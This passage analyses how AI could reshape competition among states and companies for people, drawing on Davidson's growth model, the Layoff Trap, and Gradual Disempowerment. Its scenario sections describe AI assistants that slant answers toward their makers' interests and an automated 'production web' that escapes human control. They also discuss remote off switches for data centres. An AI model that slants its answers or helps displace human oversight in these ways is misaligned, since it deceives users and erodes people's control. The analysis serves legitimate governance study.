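| Smaller countries depend on foreign AI | An offer that lasts | Washington has already cut off foreign access to a leading model |

A reason to be wanted is missing from the table because labour-replacing AI could remove it without any change in world politics.

### One country outgrowing the rest

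Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could produce nearly everything without conquering anyone. Large economies have recently grown at roughly steady rates, so a country with eight times Britain's output tends to keep about that lead. But if AI and robots did all the work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, so a bigger economy might grow faster.

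Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. Suppose two economies that don't trade start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/1200, so they begin by growing at 5% and 3.3% a year. After 15 years they produce 240 and 80. After 19 years they produce 1,200 and 109, and the leader's share has risen from 60% to 92%. (The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so growth would have to slow before then.)

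Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States had 25% of world output and the other countries traded freely with each other, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

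The leader would also have to do without foreign supplies such as Dutch chipmaking machines. That might temporarily cut its output to a third, but its rivals would suffer too, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy technology. American companies would earn a lot by selling AI to German factories, which already have the machines and workers needed to build robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where others could study them. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks such a ban would most likely come about through America and its allies extending their chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

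The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when early industrialisers pulled ahead of other countries, and says the administration wants global dominance through technology exports. These exports can make other countries dependent on American AI, but they also help those countries grow.

Davidson's conclusions are tentative, and most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. If it did, people in the leading country might live very well, but competition would protect little of what they had. Suppose the country could afford to give each resident $200,000 a year, other countries would offer at most $20,000, and moving would cost a resident the equivalent of $5,000 a year. The government would then need to give each resident only $15,000 a year to keep them from leaving, though it might give far more for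 other reasons.

The leading country would also have less to fear from unrest at home. 80,000 Hours points out that a single dominant power faces no external threat. Norwegian workers and ordinary Omanis gained when their rulers feared revolutionaries with foreign support, but revolutionaries would struggle to find such support if every other state were weak.

A lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the energy available in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the energy in space, because other countries would have good reason to resist.

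A single company could in theory outgrow the rest of the world too. If it had $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital everywhere else. Davidson considers this unlikely, because the company would need both a monopoly on the best AI and a government that didn't intervene.

### Merging a country's AI companies

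A government that feared losing the AI race might merge its own AI companies. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which an American company, Apex AI, automates its research in 2029 and Chinese companies are only months behind. The US government responds with "Project Fortress", which puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers.

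By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and most citizens can use only limited versions of the technology. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another large developer. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory, so the proposal fails. When people ask their AI assistants about the merger, the assistants, which run on models made by one of the two companies, answer that it serves the national interest.

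Project Fortress would end companies' competition for users and AI researchers, so researchers could no longer threaten to join a competitor if their employer did something they opposed. People might still prefer a foreign company's AI, but a government that saw AI as a weapon would probably restrict access to it.

Actual American policy in 2026 is much looser. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that the military made agreements with eight AI companies in May. Having eight suppliers lets the military bargain for better terms, so it has a reason to keep the companies separate. In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most capable models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

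The closest thing to a central body is the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders Trump named in October. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no budget or legal authority. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timeline, while Microsoft and Amazon declined. One of the force's four leaders also chairs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

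The task force could still weaken competition without merging any companies. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the government may let AI companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. That could make AI safer, but it would also give rivals a place to agree on similar terms for users or to write standards that newcomers can't afford to meet.

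Other proposals would give the public part ownership of the companies. OpenAI has floated a plan for each leading American developer to give 5% of its shares to a public fund. Tom's Hardware puts OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation. That is roughly $125 for each American, which would pay $5 a year at a 4% return. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

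A government that owned part of every AI company would earn more if they stopped competing. With a 5% stake, it would probably care more about voters' interest in cheap AI than about the dividends, but a much larger stake could change that. Quartz also raises the concern that allies might distrust American AI companies the way Washington distrusted the Chinese company Huawei.

Others want full public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Investors haven't done so. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

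A state can nationalise AI companies without merging them. It could own two and make them compete, or run one public company alongside private ones. A public company might even serve people whom no private company wants as customers. Competition suffers when the state puts everything into one project and prevents anyone else from building an alternative.

### Two blocs with closed borders

China has been recruiting foreign scientists while making it harder for its own to leave. Since early 2026, officials have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September they began telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. *China's New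 Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules that let the authorities stop engineers and company founders from leaving.

The government's worries had grown when Meta bought Manus, an AI company from China, for $2 billion. Beijing forced Meta to undo the deal.

The bidding model predicts this, since a state has the strongest reason to block the departure of the people its rivals would pay most to attract. The controls may also backfire, since an ambitious young engineer might now leave before she becomes important enough to need permission.

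A researcher quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects students and mid-career engineers to become less mobile, while famous researchers and founders keep moving between countries because they have the connections and money. The newer Chinese rules make it less certain that the famous will be able to keep moving. For students, American visa limits may matter as much as anything China does.

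Like East Germany's pensioners, people whose work nobody needed would be free to leave, but the other bloc would be more likely to refuse them entry than West Germany was. An exit ban and an entry ban both stop a person from moving, but pressure on her own government helps only against an exit ban.

A world of two blocs could still have many governments competing for people. Citizens of the European Union can live in any of its 27 member states, so they would still have many countries to choose from even if Europe closed its outer border. Someone in China would have no such choice within her own bloc. The number of blocs matters less to her than the number of governments she could live under.

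Two closed blocs might also keep competing for approval, as the blocs did in the Cold War. East Germany became more generous after it built the Wall, but mostly because it feared unrest.

### Rulers who return each other's exiles

Many Uruguayans fled to Argentina after the 1973 coup in Uruguay. In March 1976 the Argentine army also took power, and two months later gunmen murdered two exiled Uruguayan politicians, Zelmar Michelini and Héctor Gutiérrez Ruiz, in Buenos Aires. By then Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and several other South American dictatorships were working together in Operation Condor, a secret programme to track, kidnap and kill each other's exiles. The Uruguayans had found refuge in a rival state, but it no longer protected them from the government they had fled.

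Rulers can gain from agreeing not to shelter each other's dissidents, even when they dislike each other. Suppose a ruler gains 1 by sheltering a rival's dissidents, because they embarrass the rival, but loses 3 when the rival shelters his. Each ends up with −2 if both shelter dissidents and 0 if both refuse, so they are better off cooperating. Either could gain 1 by cheating, but the other would notice and start sheltering dissidents again.

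A worldwide agreement between governments to stop competing for people would be hard to maintain, because an exile needs only one country that refuses to take part. English lords had a similar problem after the Black Death, when they tried to stop each other from hiring runaway workers. During the Cold War, rivalry between the superpowers protected some exiles because each side liked to show off defectors from the other. If only two powers remained and they became friendly, dissidents could lose the protection of both.

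If governments no longer wanted ordinary emigrants' work, they might pay other states to keep the emigrants away and wouldn't need a pact of this kind. In 2016 the European Union promised Turkey up to €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey, who had no vote there or in the EU, and Turkey agreed to stop irregular crossings to Greece.

### Countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries have no company that can build the best AI models. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that these countries have more to fear from AI than the United States does. American voters can tax and regulate the leading companies, while people elsewhere have to hope that American voters and companies will share the benefits with them.

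The United States has restricted foreign access to AI models several times in 2026. The first organisations to get Anthropic's Claude Mythos included no foreign firms or governments, and Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to expand the list. Later, during a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the administration imposed export controls that effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released a newer version, but other governments now know that Washington can cut off their access.

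A government that relied on American AI to run its hospitals and tax office could still try to attract residents, but it could deliver what it offered them only while it had access to that AI. The supplier could also attach conditions, such as returning a dissident or changing a law, and a country that couldn't function without the service would find it hard to refuse.

Leicht thinks most countries would be worse off if they built their own AI. A country that forces its companies to use weaker domestic AI makes their products less competitive, so it has to protect those companies too, and soon much of the economy needs protection. Taiwan and South Korea did well after a period of protection, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world during it. A country that cut itself off from the best AI would probably grow more slowly than the rest of the world, and opening up again would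 become more painful each year.

Leicht suggests that countries bargain for access instead. American companies need land and electricity for data centres, and a country that provides them could ask for guaranteed use of the AI they run. Washington would have a lot to lose by breaking such a deal, because the computers would be on foreign soil. Some countries have other leverage. The Netherlands makes machines that chipmakers can't do without, South Korea makes advanced memory, and Germany and Japan have skilled manufacturers.

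This gloomy picture may be wrong for several reasons, some of which Leicht concedes. The argument assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers keep most of the gains. A model a few months behind the best may be good enough for most purposes, though not for defending a network against a hacker with a better model. Countries on the periphery could also keep getting richer in absolute terms. Leicht suspects that Chinese companies are giving up on open-weight models, which would leave dependent countries without a fallback, but Amazon has just released a strong open-weight model.

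The remedies have limits too. Leicht admits that a machine or skill the world needs today may become obsolete. A successful deal protects the country as a whole, but its government could still keep the benefits from its people.

Depending on foreign AI costs a country less if several companies compete to sell it. Say an AI system adds €10 million a year to a German factory's revenue and costs €1 million to run. A single supplier could charge nearly €10 million, but competing suppliers would push the price towards €1 million. Davidson thinks the Germans might then capture most of the gains. If Washington merged its AI companies into one project, it could therefore hurt foreign users as well as American ones. Competition wouldn't help, though, if the American government ordered all the companies to stop selling.

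### How many rivals are enough?

In the bidding model, two keen bidders are enough to give someone nearly everything she is worth to them, but only if she can move between them and they don't collude. Two governments would find it easier to collude than twenty would, because they can easily watch each other.

Having more countries also makes people less likely to be trapped in one. Suppose each foreign country has a 30% chance of refusing to admit a particular person, independently of the others. If only one other country exists, she has a 30% chance of being stuck. With ten other countries, the chance falls to about one in 170,000.

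That figure is far too optimistic if every country turns her away for the same reason. If machines can do her work everywhere, ten governments may all decide in the same year that they don't need her. Extra countries would still help a little, since one of them might want people for an unusual reason, such as religion or a wish to populate an empty region. But they protect her much better against one bad ruler than against a worldwide fall in people's value to states.

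The rival states also have to be good enough to live in. Someone in a rich democracy gains little leverage from thirty poor dictatorships that would welcome her.

### Agreements to slow AI

Rivalry between states can be dangerous because each may rush to build AI it can't control. In September 2026, the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). American and Chinese officials were holding talks that month.

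Some people want to end the race by putting the most advanced AI into a single project. 80,000 Hours acknowledge that this could have large benefits. A sole developer would face no pressure from competitors to skimp on safety, and fewer people could misuse the technology to make biological weapons. If power were concentrated in one country, the risk of war between great powers would also disappear. But countries might take more risks while fighting over who would control the project, and regulation or treaties might achieve much of the same safety without a single project. 80,000 Hours think it is unclear whether concentrating power would reduce the other risks from AI overall.

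An agreement's effect on ordinary people depends on what it covers. A limit on training more powerful models would still let companies compete on price or privacy, and states could still offer better schools or easier visas. It might even preserve people's leverage for longer by delaying when their work loses its value. Agreements among companies not to hire each other's engineers, or among states not to accept each other's dissidents, would weaken people's leverage without making AI safer.

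The Cold War had both kinds of agreement and a third kind that helped people directly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, but they went on competing for the world's approval. Two years later, Congress tied trade benefits for communist countries to whether they let their citizens emigrate. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union and 34 other states promised to respect human rights and make it easier for families to reunite across borders. Moscow often broke those promises, but dissidents could now cite an agreement it had signed.

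An AI agreement could affect how people are treated even if it never mentions them. An enforcement body would have to uphold it, probably by controlling the most advanced chips. If that body also decided who could use AI, it would become everyone's only supplier, and people it treated badly could not switch to another.

### Coordination without a single ruler

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The country where a company is based would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Foreign rivals would then have less reason to race the company or sabotage it, since they would profit if it succeeded.

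Bostrom compares this with an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Even if all Americans had equal shares, the worldwide Gini coefficient for ownership of the project would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for existing stock ownership.

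This comparison is less favourable to people without savings. A poor American would own part of the national project but probably no shares in a listed company. A poor person in India would own nothing either way, unless a charity or government bought shares for her. Bostrom suggests such purchases, and also expects taxes on the companies' profits to pay for public services in many countries. People who owned shares would keep the income from them if they moved abroad, which would give other states a reason to want them.

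Bostrom considers a version with one leading company and a version with several, and leaves the choice open. If there were one leader, governments might hold back its competitors and let it buy them. Users would then no longer have companies competing for them and would have to rely on shareholders and regulators. If there were several companies, users could still switch, and competition would pass some of the profits on to them. But a company that refused to sell a harmful product might lose the business to another, which Bostrom counts in favour of having only one or very few.

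Another design would put most of the world's advanced computing power under one international body, while many states kept the ability to stop it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off data centres remotely or vote for a pause in AI development. As a last resort, a state could destroy the data centres with missiles, so the body would build them far from cities. The body itself could use the most advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as developing defences.

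These powers might prevent one ruler from using the body to dominate everyone else. But they belong to governments, and being able to switch off a data centre doesn't give a government any reason to treat its own people well. A group of rulers could also get favours for themselves by threatening to use the switches.

The same design would allocate computing power partly by population, which could matter more to ordinary people than the off switches. If a country received computing power worth $5,000 a year for each resident, a newcomer who otherwise cost it $4,000 a year would leave it $1,000 better off. States would have a reason to want even people who couldn't work and owned nothing. They would also have a reason to stop people from leaving, as Russian landowners did with their peasants, so the rule would have to count only residents who were free to leave.

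## Can rivalry itself push people aside?

Rivalry can push people aside if looking after them costs money and brings no return. A company or state that spends less on people has more left to invest, and it may eventually outgrow rivals that spend more. This can happen without a merger, a conquest or a runaway lead, and in some versions of the argument, having more rivals makes the problem worse.

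The bidding model already includes a mild form of the problem, because when a person has negative value to every bidder, each would rather she went to a rival. According to the objection, a bidder who takes her in anyway may also fall behind, and then have less to offer her or anyone else.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever rebels. It says that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems needed human labour and thought. AI removes that need, and anyone who keeps people involved out of loyalty risks losing to a competitor who doesn't.

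A company that leaves investment decisions to people may decide more slowly than a rival that uses AI. It also has to spend years training experts, while the rival can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that involving people in important work could come to look irresponsible, like letting a child help with surgery. Customers and investors might then oppose a manager who wanted to keep her staff.

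Duvenaud also thinks competition could turn governments against protest. People whose only income is a state payment would have free time and a strong reason to campaign for a bigger one. If 30% or 40% of the population did this, he expects a state that gave protesters as much freedom as they have today would collapse, so governments that restricted protest would have an advantage. But pensioners already have free time and often live on state payments, and they haven't made democracies ungovernable. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, also doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a government to take away political freedoms.

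The argument about culture is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as things that spread by being copied. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers. Competition for attention already rewards some content that people regret watching.

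One reply is that people will go on shaping culture as long as they have money to spend on it. Duvenaud accepts that someone may always make films and books for people, but expects this to be a small niche compared with what machines produce for each other. A small niche could still be a very good one, so the danger to culture seems to depend largely on whether people keep their income and political power.

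### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models part of the argument about companies. It starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker with AI gets the whole saving, but her lost spending hurts every company she used to buy from.

Suppose seven identical companies make up an industry. A worker costs $100,000 a year, and AI can do her job for $30,000, so replacing her saves $70,000. She finds other income worth 30% of her old wage, so her income falls by $70,000. She spends half her income on the industry's products, so the seven companies lose $35,000 in sales. Her employer bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5,000. It therefore gains $65,000 by replacing her, although the industry gains only $35,000.

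Suppose the yearly cost of adapting a job to AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. Each company automates until the next job would cost $65,000 to adapt, which means replacing 65% of its workers. The companies' combined profits would be highest if they all stopped at 35%.

In general, the share of jobs that each company automates is

(s − ℓ/N) / k

where s is the saving per job, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per job, N is the number of companies and k is the cost of adapting the hardest job. If one owner controlled all the companies, ℓ would replace ℓ/N, because that owner would bear the whole loss. The excess automation is therefore ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of companies.

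| Companies | Jobs automated | Gain in yearly profit per original job | Fall in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,100 | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | $4,600 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% | $1,600 | 46% |
| 100 | 70% | $100 | 49% |

Companies can foresee all this and still keep automating. If one of the seven stopped at 35% while the others went to 65%, it would give up about $4,500 a year per job and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. It doesn't help if AI produces more than the worker did. Each company then automates further to win customers from the others, but because they all do this, none gains customers.

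Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested several policies. The table applies their formulas to the industry with seven companies.

| Policy | Jobs companies automate | Most profitable level for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| The same basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| A tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles the income laid-off workers recover | 67% | 50% |
| Giving workers half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
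| A pact among five of the seven companies | 45% in the pact, 65% outside it | 35% |
| A tax of $30,000 on each automated job | 35% | 35% |

A basic income and a profit tax leave automation unchanged because neither affects what a company gains from one more layoff. Retraining narrows the gap, mainly by making layoffs less harmful. Only the automation tax closes it, by charging each company for the sales its rivals lose. But closing the gap is a narrow goal, and a laid-off worker would probably rather have a good basic income than a tax that saved somebody else's job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that a basic income would raise living standards.

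An automation tax would also be hard to collect, since companies could dispute which jobs AI had replaced. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the tokens that AI models process, partly because cloud companies could check how many tokens a customer uses. But they would tax only final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. Their tax could raise money to support people, but it would do little to discourage the layoffs in this model.

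The model makes some strong assumptions. It has one industry and one period, and in the main version the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Even if they spent half their profits on them, the seven companies would still automate 61% of jobs. The result depends more on the assumption that laid-off workers stay poorer. If they moved into better-paid work, companies would automate too little, because each would get only part of the workers' extra spending.

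The model also overstates the combined loss to everyone. In its main version, the industry sells the same quantity of goods however many workers it replaces, so the lost revenue comes entirely from lower prices. The losses to owners and laid-off workers are real, but the lower prices benefit anyone who still has an income.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the trap would show up as mass layoffs with falling profits. When they wrote in March 2026, layoffs hadn't reached the necessary scale, and they present the trap as a danger rather than something already under way.

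### Could companies prosper by selling to each other?

No single company has much reason to keep its customers from becoming poor, even though household spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A customer can use her purchasing power to get a lower price or a better product, because the company loses the sale if she goes elsewhere, but she can't use it to keep her job, because she spends most of her wage at companies that don't employ her.

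Companies might not need households at all. If the seven companies sold only to other businesses, and layoffs therefore didn't reduce their sales, each would automate 70% of its jobs, and profits would rise by $24,500 per original job instead of $1,600. In the layoff trap, owners at least have a reason to regret the layoffs and support a law against them, which is slightly reassuring by comparison.

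An economy could, in principle, run without household customers. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker, the robot maker could sell robots to the mine and a power company, and the power company could sell electricity to both. All three could make a profit and grow. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other. Once the web could supply all its own needs, those companies would have no reason to protect people as either producers or consumers.

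Somebody would still have to want the growth, such as owners who reinvest everything for decades to become richer or more powerful later, or a state that buys robots for its army. Irwin and colleagues describe two stages that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish. In the first, people earn much less from work but still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI does both the producing and the consuming. Irwin and colleagues plan only for the first, because the second occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

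Many existing companies would do badly along the way. A supermarket can't easily start selling to mines, so it would benefit if the government gave households money. Supermarkets, airlines and landlords could therefore become useful allies for people who want a basic income. They would have the most influence early on, before companies that don't need household customers outgrew them.

### A generous state and a stingy one

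The same problem can arise between states, and much depends on how they set their spending. Suppose two states each start with a yearly output of 100. Each spends some of it on its people and reinvests the rest, and every 100 reinvested adds 50 to its yearly output. The generous state spends more on its people than the stingy one.

| Yearly spending on people | Generous state's output after 10 years | Stingy state's output after 10 years | Stingy state's size relative to the generous one after 10 years | After 30 years |
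|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of output against 5% | 2,900 | 4,900 | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| A fixed 20 against a fixed 5 | 4,600 | 5,500 | 1.18 times | 1.19 times |

If both states spend a fixed share of output on their people, the generous one grows by 40% a year and the stingy one by 47.5%, so the gap keeps widening. If they instead spend fixed amounts to maintain a fixed standard of living, the gap soon stops growing. The generous state ends up permanently about five months behind its rival, and after ten years it is spending only 0.4% of its output on its people.

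The gap also depends on how fast economies can grow. If reinvestment earned 5% a year instead of 50%, the stingy state would be only 1.24 times as large after 30 years even with fixed shares. The objection is therefore much more worrying if AI makes growth extremely fast.

After about 27 years, people in the stingy state do better, because 5% of its output is then worth more than 20% of the generous state's output. Someone who cared only about her grandchildren might prefer the stingy state, if she could trust it to keep paying the 5%.

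The example treats spending on people as a pure cost. That is a poor description of most states today, because schools and hospitals help the economy grow, but it would become more accurate if AI replaced workers.

### Has rivalry made states worse before?

Duvenaud thinks competition pushed states to treat people better when people were useful, and that it could push the other way when they aren't. He told 80,000 Hours a story from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the eighteenth century, armies of ordinary men with muskets were replacing knights and untrained peasants, and Prussia began to educate its people because such armies needed educated soldiers. The elite didn't want a more powerful population, but it accepted one to avoid losing wars. An army of drones would remove this military reason for educating people.

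Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue more generally in International Studies Quarterly (2024) that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They argue that an apparently useful invention can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

There is some evidence that rivalry makes states adopt technology faster. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among them. This supports the claim that governments would hurry to use AI. It is much weaker evidence that they would neglect their people, since many of those technologies needed educated workers.

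States also face less competitive pressure than companies do. A company that loses money for long enough goes bankrupt, but a state that grows slowly usually survives, and conquest has been rare since 1945. Denmark, for example, spends a great deal on its people and is in no obvious danger of being taken over by a neighbour that spends less. A government has to worry about its rivals only to the extent that falling behind would harm it.

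Rivalry could push people aside mainly through war. The engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a classic model of combat in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. In that model, an army with 19% more drones of the same quality destroys the entire enemy force and keeps 54% of its own. A five-month lag could therefore decide a war, even though it would hardly affect anyone's standard of living. Real wars don't follow the model this closely, and defenders often have an advantage. Nuclear weapons also protect countries with much smaller economies, unless AI makes it possible to disarm them.

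### If support is cheap, is it safe?

The most hopeful reply is that growth shrinks the cost of looking after people to a tiny share of output. In the example with fixed spending, that share fell from 20% to 0.4% in ten years. Hardly any government would abandon its people to save 0.4% of output, and voters would have a good chance of stopping one that tried.

However, cheap support doesn't give people leverage. If the government stops paying, it still saves the 0.4% and loses nothing that it needs from them. With growth, even a weak reason to be kind, such as pensioners' votes, can lead to more support, but the government still needs to have such a reason.

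Supporting people may not stay cheap either. Food and medicine could become very inexpensive while land and energy became scarce, because automated companies would want them too. Suppose a family's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, but the rent on its land rises from $5,000 to $120,000 because a data centre could use the site. The family is richer by most measures but can't afford to stay. Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes by saying they encourage older people to leave houses too big for them. He imagines others one day making the same argument about an acre of land that supports one human family but could run millions of digital minds.

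Wiblin replied that the Earth is tiny compared with the rest of the solar system, so AI companies would give up very little by leaving people some of it. That seems right if someone can commit everyone to doing so. Without such an agreement, another company may still want the land that one company leaves to people, however much room there is in space.

### Owners who want to be generous

Another reply is that AI systems will do what their owners tell them. If people own the companies and the AI is loyal, the profits go to people, who can spend them as they like. Loyal AI could also warn its owners about the race and help them find a way out.

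Duvenaud calls loyal AI the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it is enough. It lets each owner pursue her own aims, but it doesn't change what her rivals do. If she tells her AI to keep 1,000 unnecessary employees and a competitor tells his to build another factory, his company will probably grow faster. She may be happy to accept that. But over time, owners who choose growth as he does will hold a larger share of the economy, even if most owners started out with her priorities. Governments might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and allow everyone else only versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

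Owners' share of wealth can shrink even when nobody takes anything from them. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution but missed much of the new wealth from factories. Something similar can happen to small investors now. When he gave the interview in August 2025, AI companies such as Anthropic were still private, so bigger investors could invest in them directly but an average person could not.

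The aristocracy is a less frightening example than it first appears, because many of its families stayed rich for generations. If ordinary people owned enough shares to live on, they could lose most of their relative power and still be very comfortable, but this wouldn't help anyone who started with no shares.

### Agreeing on a minimum

Rivals could also agree on a minimum standard for how they treat people. If both states in the example spent 20% of their output on their people, they would grow at the same rate, so neither would fall behind.

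Companies can't rely on promises to each other to limit automation. In the layoff model, a company gains by breaking such a pact whatever the others do, and its rivals would struggle to see how much of its work it had automated. A government can solve the problem with a law that covers every company, as it does with safety rules and minimum wages. If the law applies in only one country, though, companies may move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a charge on imports based on the automation used to make them, similar to the charge some countries apply for carbon.

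States have no government above them, so they have to enforce their own agreements, which they sometimes manage to do. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, to stop each other from cutting rates to attract those companies. But the United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its own multinationals. An agreement on how to treat people could fail in the same way, since the state with the biggest lead would have the least need to sign.

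Having fewer rivals might help protect people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to weaken protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive when only two states compete. Two governments can watch each other closely, whereas an agreement among fifty could collapse if one or two cheated. More bidders mean better offers for people whom states want, but for people who are only a burden to states, they may mean that more governments have to keep the same promise.

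80,000 Hours' interview ends up treating this kind of coordination as the most likely way out. AI could make it much easier, for example by enforcing a treaty through a system that every side has inspected and trusts. Duvenaud worries that the ability to make such agreements may grow just as people's influence shrinks. If it arrives too late, the parties may no longer have much reason to include ordinary people.
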